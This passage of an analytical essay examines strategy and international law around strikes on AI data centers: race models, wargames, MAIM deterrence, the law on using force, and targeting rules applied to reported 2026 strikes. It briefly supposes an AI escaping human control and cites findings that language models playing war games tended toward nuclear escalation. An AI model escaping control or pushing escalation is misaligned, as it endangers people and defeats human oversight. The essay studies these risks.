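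That is true only in the strict sense. In their revised table, racing never does worse than holding back, and it does better if the rival races (1 instead of 0), so a government with any doubt about its rival would still race. Their better argument, which the table leaves out, is that a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. They also warn readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers, but the conclusion depends on an exact tie.

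*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* compares the AGI race with a nuclear standoff. ("Preemption" here means deploying AGI before the rival does, not bombing anyone.) In the nuclear case, a state gains by attacking first only if the prize is worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

where π is the chance that the attack disarms the enemy, D is the damage the state suffers if it doesn't, and I is the cost of trying. Suppose π is 0.1, I is 10 and D is 1,000. The prize must then be worth more than (10 + 900) / 0.1 = 9,100. If D doubles to 2,000, the threshold rises to 18,100. The more terrible a nuclear war would be, the less a state has to gain from starting one.

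In the AGI race, D, the harm from a disaster, drops out of the formula. A state that waits does not escape the disaster, because its rival may deploy a dangerous AI anyway and everyone would suffer equally. Fear of disaster therefore gives neither state a reason to wait, however severe the harm would be.

A missile strike on a nuclear power's data center is more like the nuclear case. A government that decides not to launch one avoids the retaliation, so all of the expected damage is a reason not to strike. The comparison suggests that fear of war will do more to stop states from bombing data centers than fear of AI does to stop them from building data centers. But a frightened government still has a motive to use force, since holding back its own AI development won't protect it from a reckless rival.

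*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also models two states, each of which either races toward superintelligence or pauses. In one possible outcome, a "safe loss", the rival wins but the losing country comes to no harm. The gap between the two states matters in the model because the leader can pause from a position of strength, while the state behind is tempted to cut corners to catch up. This suggests that if a strike wiped out the leader's advantage, neither country could slow down for safety without risking falling behind. Supporters of sabotage rarely discuss this drawback.

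These models show what follows if governments value certain outcomes in certain ways, but none of them can be used to estimate how likely a war is. In Root's versions, the same two countries sabotage each other or find reasons to cooperate, depending on whether the modeler counts the risks they share.

### What players do in wargames

Wargames use human players instead of payoffs, and the players argue, misunderstand one another and change their minds. The best-known one about AI, Intelligence Rising, usually has four teams, some of which play governments such as those of the United States and China. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 players, including former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator announced that this had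 raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers have found that companies usually end up in a race, and often stress safety when they talk to governments while neglecting it internally. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes take military action to stop whoever is ahead from deploying "radically transformative AI", and the developers have become more concerned about this over time. Disrupting the chip supply in the game slows AI progress without stopping it, and makes the situation less stable.

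These results show that intelligent people, some with experience in government, can persuade themselves to attack within an afternoon. We can't infer from them how often real leaders would do the same, because players don't face the consequences of starting a war. Some of the escalation also comes from the people who run the games. In Paris, the moderator connected the chip ban to an invasion of Taiwan, so that connection is evidence of what the designers expect.

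RAND's exercises are closer to real government procedure. In the "Two Moonshots" exercise, participants advised on how the United States should respond to the development of an AGI. RAND reports that their advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to develop it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required cutting short the government's usual decision process.

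This agrees with Burdette and Demelash's finding that belief in a first-mover advantage makes an attack more tempting. It also adds to their list of conditions. In the usual process, a skeptical official would ask how anyone knows what the chips in a particular building are doing, but the people most convinced of the danger would be the most willing to skip that question.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite experiments by Rivera and colleagues, who found in 2024 that language models playing war games showed worrying tendencies toward nuclear escalation. Today's models are far more capable and may behave differently. But the finding matters if governments ask AI for advice during a crisis over AI, when they would have little time to check its reasoning.

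*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and several co-authors, describes in detail how the next few years might go. It was written as a story, without players making the decisions. In it, China steals an advanced American model, and the United States responds with cyberattacks on China's leading AI project. The attacks do little damage because China has gathered much of its computing power at one well-protected site. Both countries then move forces toward Taiwan, and American officials later consider kinetic attacks on Chinese data centers. The story is a useful example of how one step could lead to the next, but it is no stronger evidence that these steps will happen than any other forecast by the same people.

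### When only missiles are left

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence could come to depend on missiles alone, as the failed cyberattack in *AI 2027* illustrates. AI companies are likely to improve their security as the stakes rise, and they could use large numbers of AIs to find and fix flaws in their own software. Better surveillance would also make it harder to plant a saboteur. If these defenses succeeded, deterrence would depend on the threat of a missile strike, which might start a nuclear war.

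A state might notice that a rival has begun hiding its most advanced AI work, wrongly conclude that the work is happening in a particular data center, and fire missiles at that site to show that its threats are serious. The strike would kill people, and the real project would keep running elsewhere. A cyberattack on the same site would waste some computing time and might go unnoticed.

The situation could become unstable even if some states kept the ability to hack their rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a single nuclear power without that ability might see no alternative to missiles. They also doubt that cyberattacks work as well as MAIM requires, because even countries with strong hackers have rarely used them to do severe, well-aimed damage in wartime. If they are right, states already lack an effective option between mild sabotage and missile strikes.

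Deterrence also requires everyone important to understand the arrangement. A leader who doesn't believe that advanced AI threatens other countries will not expect an attack, and so will not be deterred. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare this to the danger in nuclear deterrence that there is always "someone who doesn't get the word". They still think deterrence deserves further study, because an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of nuclear war, and they can't tell which risk is greater.

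Governments could prepare for this problem before security improves by adopting the red lines, remote sites and inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. Inspections would make a mistaken strike less likely, because a state could check a suspected building instead of guessing. A shared off-switch would help even more, because it could still stop a project peacefully once hacking no longer worked.

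If a data center is far from cities, a missile aimed at it is less likely to look like an attack on the capital. But countries also keep nuclear missiles in remote places. The United States has silos on the Great Plains, and China has built hundreds in its northern deserts. The country under attack would have little reassurance about an approaching missile's target unless the data center was far from both cities and silos.

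Clear red lines would make surprise less likely, but they would also put more pressure on states to act once a rival crossed one. The reply to the worry about escalation is therefore strongest if states negotiate inspections early, while they could still turn to milder options, such as cyberattacks, if the talks failed. If they wait until their AI projects are secure against hackers, missile strikes will be the only threat they can use in negotiations.

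### Wartime strikes and a first strike in peacetime

In October 2026, after Russia attacked Ukrainian data centers, Ukraine attacked Russian ones. Russia lost the use of several important sites but did not use its nuclear weapons, which is some evidence that attacking a nuclear power's data centers need not lead to nuclear war.

The Sasovo case is weak evidence about a Chinese or American first strike. Ukraine had no means of destroying Russia's nuclear arsenal, and after years of war Russian leaders knew roughly what Ukraine could do, so they had no reason to mistake a drone over Sasovo for the start of such an attempt.

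A peacetime missile strike on a data center in Texas or Inner Mongolia would itself start a war. The country attacked would have no earlier attacks from which to judge where the attacker was likely to stop, and it would know that the attacker had enough nuclear weapons to do far worse. Both governments would have to work out each other's limits within hours, and they might disagree about how important AI is.

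## Whether a state may threaten or use force against a foreign data center

A peacetime missile strike on a foreign data center would almost certainly be illegal as well as dangerous. The law on when a state may use force (*jus ad bellum*) is separate from the rules on what an army may hit once a war has begun. Lawyers writing in Just Security, an online law journal, analyzed Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers under the wartime rules without asking whether Iran had any right to attack the UAE and Bahrain.

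### The ban and its exceptions

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids "the threat or use of force" against the territory or political independence of any state. The Charter allows two exceptions.

The Security Council can authorize force under Chapter VII if it finds a threat to the peace. No attack needs to have occurred, so the Council could lawfully approve a strike on an AI project that it considered dangerous. Approval would require nine of the 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France.

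Article 51 preserves each state's right to defend itself, or an ally that asks for help, "if an armed attack occurs". The force must be necessary and proportionate, and the state must report it to the Security Council. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the state using force bears the burden of justifying it.

A government can also consent to foreign military action on its territory. If an AI escaped human control in an ally's data center and the ally asked for help destroying the building, a strike would raise few problems under Article 2(4).

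### Is training a model an armed attack?

The harder case is a strike without consent. Suppose state A, which is at peace, starts a 100-day training run on its own soil for a model forbidden by an international agreement that A never joined. State B, which did join, considers the model a grave danger and wants to bomb the site. No legal scholar appears to have published an analysis of such a strike, so the conclusions here about A and B are inferences from the general rules and from cases about other weapons.

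B would first have to show that A had attacked it. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, held in Nicaragua's case against the United States that only the "most grave forms of the use of force" are armed attacks, as Newswav's *Beyond the brink* notes. Terranova's *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* gives examples that most states would accept: troops crossing a border, a bombardment with major effects, or a cyberattack that kills people or badly damages property. Training a model is a calculation inside A's own building and is none of these.

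The answer could change if state A's AI escaped its control and began shutting down state B's power grid. A might reply that it neither ordered nor wanted the harm. *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (Buchan, 2026) examines how intention and causation affect a state's responsibility in cases involving AI.

B might instead invoke the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, under which a state may use force against an armed group abroad if the host government won't or can't stop the group's attacks. The doctrine is controversial, and nobody has established that it covers an AI acting on its own. Terranova wants to drop the word "unable", because poor countries will often be unable to stop terrorists who use AI, and would then lose the protection of their sovereignty through no fault of their own. The same would be true of a poor country with a rogue AI in its only large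 data center. B's legal case would still be much stronger after the escape than before it, but by then destroying one building might achieve little.

### Is an attack imminent?

Most lawyers accept that a state may use force in self-defense before it is attacked. The usual test comes from an incident in 1837, when British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later insisted that Britain show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

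B can't meet this test on day 60 of the run, because it has 40 days left to deliberate and can still try sanctions or negotiation. On day 99 B has much less time, but completing the model would still not be an attack. A's leaders would have to decide to use it against B, and they may have no such plan.

B might answer that a superintelligence could kill everyone as soon as it was finished, without anyone deciding that it should. That would make the harm imminent, but Article 51 concerns attacks, and a disaster that A's leaders neither want nor expect is more like a reactor accident than an invasion.

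According to Middle East Eye, the international lawyer Marko Milanovic distinguishes a strict test of imminence, based on time, from a broader causal test. Under the causal test, the enemy must intend and be able to attack, and the defender must have reached its last opportunity to prevent it. Israel, the United Kingdom and Australia have advanced versions of the causal test, according to Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026). Milanovic distinguishes both tests from preventive self-defense, which almost all states and lawyers reject.

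Part of B's argument is strong under the causal test. A can copy a finished model abroad within minutes, so the last days of training may be B's last chance to stop it by bombing one site. But Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, notes that even this reading requires the enemy to have irrevocably committed itself to attacking once it has the weapon. B would need evidence of that commitment, and a large training run doesn't provide it.

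Lawyers developed the test for hostile governments, so the broad reading helps B most if A is an enemy that has promised to destroy B. It helps least in the case that worries Yudkowsky, where A's scientists believe they are building something safe and useful.

### What governments said about Osirak and Iran

The closest legal precedent is Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor. Twelve days after the raid, the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 487*, which quoted Article 2(4) and condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter. The Council also said that Iraq was entitled to redress and affirmed every state's right to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. All 15 members, including Israel's ally the United States, voted in favor. The General Assembly went further in *Resolution 36/27*, calling the raid an act of aggression.

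If the Council treated a data center the same way, B would owe A compensation, which for a site like OpenAI's in Abilene could reach tens of billions of dollars. But the Council also stressed that Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, while Israel had not joined. A has refused the agreement that B belongs to, so it would probably get less sympathy than Iraq did. Syria, which had hidden its reactor, got very little in 2007. Terry Gill, a professor of military law, warns in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) that silence from other governments does not show that they accept a new legal right, and he finds no sign that a right of "forcible counterproliferation" has emerged.

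Israel justified its June 2025 strikes on Iran partly by telling the Security Council that it faced an "existential and imminent threat", according to Just Security. Gill rejects the argument because there was no open sign that Iran was preparing a nuclear attack and because negotiations were still under way. A minority of lawyers disagreed with Gill's position. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* argues that Israel lawfully responded to an imminent attack.

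In 2026, the United States instead justified its strikes on Iran as part of an ongoing armed conflict. Ambassador Michael Waltz told the Security Council in the *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) that the strikes were the latest stage of that conflict. The US State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) says that the United States does not rely on a theory of imminence. It traces the conflict to years of attacks by Iran and its allied militias, and argues that a state in an ongoing conflict need not justify each new operation separately. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* replies that any earlier attacks had long ceased and that Iran was negotiating when the United States attacked.

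Even if the American argument about Iran is right, B can't use it, because A has never attacked B. A footnote in the State Department's memorandum would be more useful to B. The department says there that the last effective chance to defend people against a hostile state's nuclear missile may come before that state has the weapon. But this is one government's opinion, and it also concerns a "self-avowedly hostile actor".

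Other governments were more lenient than the lawyers. Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026) reports that Canada and Australia supported the February 2026 strikes, while Britain, France and Germany at first said only that they had not taken part. Asia Pacific Report's *Neither preemptive nor legal* (2026) records criticism from Russia and China. Spain openly opposed the strikes and called them illegal, as Italy later did. Belgium's foreign minister conceded that the strikes broke the rules but called them justified for global security.

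These reactions suggest that B might face only minor diplomatic consequences for an illegal strike on an unpopular country. They are much weaker evidence about a strike on a country with many friends, because Iran had killed thousands of protesters a few weeks earlier and was threatening its neighbors, and several governments were afraid to offend President Trump.

### Is the threat illegal too?

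Deterrence depends on threats, and Article 2(4) covers those as well. The International Court of Justice explained in its 1996 advisory opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, that threat and use "stand together", so if using force in a given case would be illegal, a declared readiness to use it is illegal too. In *Resolution 487*, the Security Council likewise told Israel to refrain from further attacks "or threats thereof".

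If B may not bomb A's training run, it may not threaten to do so either. This is a serious problem for the upper part of the escalation ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Cold War threats of retaliation were easier to defend, because a state may lawfully respond to an attack, but under MAIM a state threatens to use force before it has been attacked. Wildeford and Delaney sketched a plan in which the United States promises "massive" retaliation for attacks on its data centers. That is closer to a lawful threat, although retaliation on that scale might well be disproportionate.

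Possessing weapons does not usually violate the rule against threatening force. The TRT World Research Centre's *The War on Iran and the Unravelling of Legal Order* interprets the 1996 opinion to mean that merely possessing nuclear weapons is not an illegal threat. A state could therefore keep missiles that can reach a rival's data centers, say nothing about them, and leave the rival to infer that it might use them. But MAIM would be safer if states stated their red lines clearly, and a clearer statement is more plainly a threat.

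An illegal threat could also undermine any agreement it produced, including one allowing the inspections that MAIM's supporters hope for. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening force in violation of the Charter. If B threatened to bomb A's data centers unless A signed a treaty admitting inspectors, a later government of A could argue that the treaty had never bound A.

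States make illegal threats fairly often and rarely suffer for it, so the rule against such threats won't stop a determined government. The rule matters more to a coalition that wants other countries to regard its threats as law enforcement.

### Sabotage without missiles

Cyber sabotage is easier to defend, but how much easier depends on its effects. Lawyers generally ask whether these resemble the effects of a physical attack. The 2013 *Tallinn Manual*, an influential guide to the law on cyberattacks, classifies Stuxnet as a use of force because it damaged centrifuges. Some of the manual's experts thought it was also an armed attack. By the same reasoning, malware that made A's chips overheat and burn out would probably be a use of force.

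Malware that spoiled a training run but left every chip working probably would not count as a use of force. The target state might lose hundreds of millions of dollars of computing time, but most governments have tied the definition of force to physical damage or injury. France and the Netherlands have said that a cyberattack without physical effects could qualify if its consequences were severe enough.

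Sabotage that does not amount to a use of force can still be illegal. States may not coerce one another in matters that each is free to decide for itself, and without a treaty, those matters include what a state does with its own computers. Many governments also hold that tampering with computers in another country violates that country's sovereignty, though Britain denies that such a separate rule exists.

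B would have a stronger legal case if A had joined the agreement and then broken it. International law lets a state respond to a breach with countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts meant to make the offender comply. Countermeasures cannot involve force, so they could justify disrupting a training run but not a missile strike. A treaty limiting AI would therefore give its members a legal basis for mild sabotage against one another, but not against outsiders.

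The threshold also affects what A may do in return. According to the ICJ, A may respond with force only if the sabotage amounts to an armed attack. The United States has long held that any illegal use of force can trigger the right of self-defense. If B burned out chips in Texas, expecting the damage to be too small to justify a military response, the United States might still claim a right to respond with force.

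### Could a treaty authorize the strike?

MIRI's draft treaty would authorize strikes on both members and non-members. Scher and colleagues justify this by citing Article 51 of the UN Charter in the treaty's text and stating that self-defense against superintelligence "may require pre-emptive actions".

The best legal argument for using force against a treaty member is that it consented by joining. The African Union's founding treaty offers a precedent, since it lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. That power belongs to the Union as a whole, and its members have not developed it in practice.

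The Treaty of Guarantee for Cyprus is closer to MIRI's draft, and its history is discouraging. In 1960 Cyprus agreed that Britain, Greece and Turkey could each act alone to restore Cyprus's constitutional order if they could not act together. Turkey relied on this clause when it invaded in 1974, and its troops are still there. Lawyers have argued ever since about whether the clause allowed military force. MIRI's draft explicitly names military action and forbids occupation, so it would avoid some of that dispute. It would still be unclear whether consent a government gave years earlier counts if the government objects just before an attack.

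Consent is also limited by peremptory norms, which are rules so fundamental that states can't contract out of them. A treaty that conflicts with one is void. Most international lawyers think the ban on aggression is such a norm. Force that a state has really agreed to is arguably not aggression, so a treaty clause that allowed force only against members might be valid.

A treaty clause authorizing strikes on non-members almost certainly would not make those strikes lawful. A treaty does not bind states that never joined it, and Article 103 of the UN Charter gives a member's Charter obligations priority over its other agreements. Parties to the treaty can promise not to object to one another's airstrikes, but they can't sign away an outside state's rights. This might change if nearly every country joined, because that would be evidence that states had accepted a broader reading of Article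 51. Gill thinks a new exception would need the support of the overwhelming majority of states, which a coalition of 180 could conceivably provide but one of 30 could not.

A state would do better to seek authorization from the Security Council. In 2004 the Council used its Chapter VII powers to require every state to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, regardless of which treaties the state had signed. The Council could likewise declare large unsupervised training runs a threat to the peace and authorize force if a country refused to stop them. Kofi Annan, the former UN secretary-general, argued that states with a good case for preventive action should take it to the Council, according to Iranians.Global. If the Council refused, there would by definition be time to try something else.

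The Security Council's refusal would not prove that the danger was distant, because a permanent member might have vetoed the proposal. A coalition led by the United States and China would control two of the five vetoes, which would make it easier to pass a resolution against North Korea. But no resolution would pass if the rogue data center belonged to Russia or to either leader of the coalition, because a permanent member can veto action against itself.

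No state has a veto in the General Assembly, which can recommend collective action when the Security Council is deadlocked, under a 1950 procedure called Uniting for Peace. *Aggression, Plain and Simple* says the Assembly could plausibly support force in this way, but other lawyers doubt that a recommendation can make an otherwise illegal attack lawful.

### An exception for extinction

The best argument for an exception is that the law would otherwise defeat its own purpose. States wrote the Charter to protect people from war. If A's model really would kill everyone within days, then by respecting A's borders B would let A's citizens die along with everyone else. The drafters, who finished their work before the first atomic bomb test, are unlikely to have wanted that.

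International law offers some support for using force against a foreign data center when a state's survival is at stake. In 1996 the ICJ could not decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons in self-defense when its "very survival" was at stake. In Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026), the law professors Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen connect this passage to an older right of self-preservation, which they think some governments have begun to revive. They consider the revival highly problematic because the right is so easy to abuse. The ICJ passage is also about self-defense, so it does not remove the requirement of an armed attack.

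A state that breaks a rule of international law can also plead necessity if it had no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. In 1967 the oil tanker *Torrey Canyon*, registered in Liberia, ran aground off Cornwall. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil before more of it reached the coast, and no government protested. The International Law Commission, the UN body that helps codify international law, later used this as an example of necessity. But the tanker was an abandoned wreck on the high seas, and under the Commission's rules necessity cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm. B could plead necessity for spoiling A's training run through a cyber operation, but probably not for bombing the building.

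*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues from the human right to life that governments must take precautions against catastrophic AI. This gives state B a good reason to complain about state A's recklessness, but a weaker reason to bomb A's data center, since the people working there have a right to life too.

The main objection to an exception is that each state would be the judge in its own case. The Center for International Policy says of preventive strikes in general that the reasoning has "no limiting principle", since any powerful state can claim that a neighbor may one day become dangerous. AI would make this worse, because if the United States and China each believed the other's training run threatened its survival, the exception would give each a legal right to bomb the other.

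The number of judges matters as well. Suppose 20 countries are able to strike A, A's project is harmless, and each country has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is deadly. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

The numbers are invented, and the figure would be lower because countries that share intelligence would often be right or wrong together. But if any government may exercise this right alone, the most frightened government makes the decision.

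A middle position is to keep the ban and accept that other states might forgive a breach. Gill says that governments have sometimes tolerated force they considered illegal, as in NATO's 1999 campaign over Kosovo. He thinks this is possible only when there is virtually no chance of a negotiated settlement and the attacker does no more than the emergency requires. B would therefore have to offer A inspections and a pause of its own first, publish its evidence, and hit only the one site. *Aggression, Plain and Simple* rejects such excuses for the war on Iran, partly because the United States and Israel did not try to win a vote at the UN. B could ask for a UN vote even if it expected a veto. If the evidence persuaded only B's allies, B would have good reason to doubt its conclusion before attacking.

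## When a data center may be attacked during a war

The law of armed conflict governs how states fight, and it binds both sides equally, whoever started the war. Even an invader may lawfully bomb enemy tanks, and neither side may bomb the other's hospitals. The law can apply from the first attack, because that attack can itself start the war. In Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, the legal scholars Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt write that Iran began an armed conflict with the UAE and Bahrain by bombarding them, so the law covered its drone attacks. A government that bombed a foreign data center in peacetime would likewise have to show that the data center was a lawful target, even if the government had a right to use force.

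### The test for a lawful target

An attacker may aim only at military objectives, and the law treats every other object as civilian. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, sets a test with two parts:

- By its nature, location, purpose or use, the object must make an effective contribution to the enemy's military action.
- Destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

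Russia and Ukraine have joined the protocol. Iran, Israel and the United States have not, but the same definition binds them as customary law.

A data center's "use" is what it is doing now, and its "purpose" is what the enemy intends to do with it later. Schmitt adds in Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* that political, economic and psychological gains do not count as military advantages, and neither does pressure on the enemy to negotiate. Several motives that analysts have suggested for Iran's strikes, such as alarming investors, therefore could not justify them.

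### Three data centers

Suppose two countries are at war, and one is considering strikes on three of the other's data centers. The first data center runs AI that analyzes intelligence for the enemy's army. It meets both parts of the test, because it helps the army fight and losing it would disrupt the army's operations.

Lawyers disagree about how an army's backups elsewhere affect the military advantage of striking a data center. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, says in *Clouds of war* (2026) that the attacker should assess the advantage as if there were no backups. Klonowska and Schmitt think a strike would still offer a definite advantage, but a smaller one. Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu of the US Military Academy argue in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) that backups can remove the advantage altogether, so the site is no longer a lawful target. The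 last two views often lead to the same decision when civilians are at risk, because a small advantage justifies very little civilian harm.

The second data center serves only banks, hospitals and shops. It is a civilian object, even if its owner fulfills a large military contract elsewhere. Klonowska and Schmitt say a data center loses that status only if the building itself serves the armed forces or is certain to do so in the future. Even storing government data may not be enough to change its status, and they give the example of personnel files on park rangers who work for the US Army Corps of Engineers.

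Alcala and Nasu would allow more attacks than Schmitt would. They say that a contract for military use of a site's equipment can be enough to show what the enemy intends, and that computers with exceptional processing power might qualify as targets because an army could turn to them. Schmitt requires evidence that would convince a reasonable commander that the enemy will use the object for military purposes, and does not consider it enough that the object could be converted to military use.

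Because every gigawatt campus has exceptional processing power, the broader view could make most of the largest AI sites in the United States and China candidates for attack as soon as the two countries went to war. Alcala and Nasu warn against presuming that any data center is a target. Their view has support in the long history of states treating oil refineries as military targets. But Schmitt's reading fits the word "purpose" better, because fast chips show what a building could be used for without showing that anyone plans to use it that way.

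The third data center serves both the army and the public. People call such a site "dual-use", but the law has no category between military objective and civilian object. Once the army's use of the building meets the test, the building is a military objective, even if civilians use most of the servers. The attacker must then consider how much the strike would harm those civilians.

Schmitt compares a campus of several buildings to a fuel depot where the army uses some of the tanks. Only those tanks can be military objectives. An attacker would similarly have to justify attacking each building on an AI campus separately.

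### What the attacker has to know

The attacker must establish all this before the strike. The law does not allow a state to bomb a building to learn what is inside, so Iran's reported aim of finding out how the Amazon sites helped its enemies is no defense. Under the prevailing view, an attacker who is in doubt must treat the object as civilian.

Some uncertainty is unavoidable in war. Klonowska and Schmitt say the acceptable amount depends on the value of the target, the strike's chance of achieving its aim, and the harm to civilians if the attacker is wrong. With a data center, the uncertainty will often be large. Buzatu explains in *Bombing Clouds* (2026) that cloud companies move work between buildings according to demand, and that outsiders can't see which building is handling a given task. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept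 that the companies may not know either.

A data center's status can also change with its use. According to Klonowska and Schmitt, a site is not a lawful target merely because it trained an AI model that the armed forces later began using. The Intercept considered Amazon's site in Indiana, which helped to build Anthropic's Claude. The American military reportedly used Claude to speed up its airstrikes on Iran. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, said that the past training would not make the site a target, but that current training might, if it improved a model that the military was using in its operations. By this reasoning, a building could become a lawful target when such training started and stop being one when it finished.

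### Weighing the harm at a shared site

Two more rules apply even when the target is a military objective. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage. The rule on precautions requires the attacker to do everything feasible to avoid or reduce that harm, for example by choosing a different weapon or time of day.

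Suppose the shared data center is a single building with 10,000 servers. The army uses 500, and a bank and a hospital network use the rest. Twenty technicians work there at night, and a missile would probably burn down the whole building.

The United States and Israel regard all of an indivisible building like this as a military objective, so they would not count the loss of the 9,500 civilian servers against the attack. The attacker still has to count harm to the technicians, anyone living nearby, and patients who would foreseeably be hurt when the hospitals lost their records.

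The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would count damage to a data center's civilian servers as part of the civilian harm. Under this view, the attacker would also have to look for a way to spare those servers, such as a cyberattack that cut off only the army's access. Schmitt holds a related minority view that if an attacker can identify and hit only the part of a building in military use, the rest remains civilian.

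Neither approach counts mere inconvenience. When Ukraine's strikes shut down Yandex, passengers' inability to order a taxi would not have counted. The loss of the service that monitored people's blood sugar might have, if the attacker could foresee that some would fall ill. Losing access to savings would count only if it had physical consequences, such as severe hunger. Lawyers have not settled whether a system's ceasing to work counts as harm if nobody is injured.

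The two approaches would often lead to the same decision about an ordinary city data center, because the greatest harm there is to people. They would differ more over a remote AI campus with few staff. If an army used a small share of the chips in each building, the ICRC would count the destruction of the rest as a large civilian loss, but that loss would not be counted under the American and Israeli approach. Moving AI sites away from cities, as supporters of MAIM recommend, would protect people but would also make the sites easier to attack lawfully.

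Moffet and Travers take a stricter view than either side. In *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, on the law blog Opinio Juris, they argue that a missile can't hit only the military servers in a shared building, so a missile strike risks being indiscriminate, which is illegal in itself. Their argument is strong where a cyberattack could achieve the same result. Where there is no such alternative, it comes close to implying that an army can protect its computers by putting them next to a hospital's, which the dominant legal view does not accept.

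### Data and staff

Proportionality covers damage to civilian "objects", and lawyers have argued for years about whether data counts as an object. The *Tallinn Manual* reports that most of its experts thought it did not, because data is intangible. Others favor a broader definition, since deleting a country's medical or tax records could do more harm than demolishing an office.

Whether data counts as an object affects both sides of the comparison. If it does, the customer data that Yandex permanently lost would itself count as civilian damage, along with any effects on people. But military data could then be a target too, as UNIDIR points out, and an attacker might claim a right to destroy part of a building to reach it. According to the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium*, a human rights center at Berkeley asked prosecutors at the International Criminal Court in 2023 to treat five Russian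 cyberattacks on Ukraine as war crimes, which would require deciding what counts as an object in cyberspace.

UNIDIR also suggests that people who work at a shared data center could lose their protection from attack. Civilians lose it only while they take a direct part in hostilities. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick et al., 2026) lists the ICRC's three conditions for direct participation: the person's act must be likely to cause military harm or to hurt protected people or property, it must cause that harm directly, and its aim must be to help one side against the other.

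An engineer who refines a model that picks targets for a current operation might meet all three conditions, though lawyers disagree. A technician who replaces broken fans is much further from the harm. A researcher training a model for the public would not meet the third condition, however dangerous the model. The law therefore does not support killing AI researchers, a step that Delaney included on his escalation ladder.

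### Verdicts on the strikes of 2026

Klonowska and Schmitt reach no final verdict on Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers, because nobody has shown publicly whether any army used the buildings. The strikes were illegal if no army used the buildings or was almost certain to use them. Moffet and Travers call the strikes likely war crimes.

If RUSI is right that Iran probably did not know who used the sites, Iran acted on a guess, and the strikes were probably illegal even if military software was running there. A war crime conviction would also require proof of what the commanders knew and intended.

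Moffet and Travers found too little information to judge the American and Israeli strikes on at least two data centers in Tehran. One reportedly had links to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to the digital rights group SMEX. That would help justify a strike if the Guards used the building for military operations, but a link alone, like a contract alone, would not be enough.

*Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026), the main legal assessment of the Russian and Ukrainian strikes, examines both countries' justifications. ANNA News, a pro-Russian outlet, reports that Milanovic and Schmitt think Ukraine's strikes may have broken the law because Ukraine offered no evidence of military use. The outlet has an interest in emphasizing criticism of Ukraine, but the point follows from the ordinary test. The lack of public evidence does not prove the strikes illegal,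 since Ukraine may have had intelligence it did not publish.

Ukraine publicly explained its attacks as retaliation, which is not a legal defense. Additional Protocol I forbids reprisals against civilian objects, so Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centers did not make Russian ones lawful targets. Each country had to show that every building it hit was a military objective. Russia's talk of a "mandatory digital detox" suggests that it wanted to disrupt civilian life, which is not a military advantage.

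Yandex's importance to the Russian state would not make it a lawful target for Ukraine either. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* criticizes this reasoning in a campaign of 21 strikes on the online retailer Wildberries. The law applies to each object separately, so evidence about one warehouse or data center does not make others with the same owner lawful targets. The state may also rely on Yandex less than it seems. *Data centre warfare* (2026), by DIESL, a research group at Aalto University and Oxford, estimates that only about 5% of Russian public-sector web domains depend directly on the company. But web domains are weak evidence of what an army runs on its private systems.

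The United States also holds that an object can be a military objective if it sustains the enemy's ability to fight, for example by earning money for the war. An attack on Yandex would be easier to justify on that basis, but most states and lawyers reject the idea because almost every successful business would qualify.

Sberbank's site at Balakovo was still under construction, according to The Moscow Times, so only its intended use could make it a lawful target. Under Schmitt's standard, Ukraine would need reliable evidence that the army was going to use the planned supercomputer. Alcala and Nasu might accept the machine's exceptional power as a sign that it would. The damage to Russia's AI capabilities described in Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) would not by itself justify an attack, since weakening a country's AI industry is an economic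 gain unless its armed forces depend on that industry.

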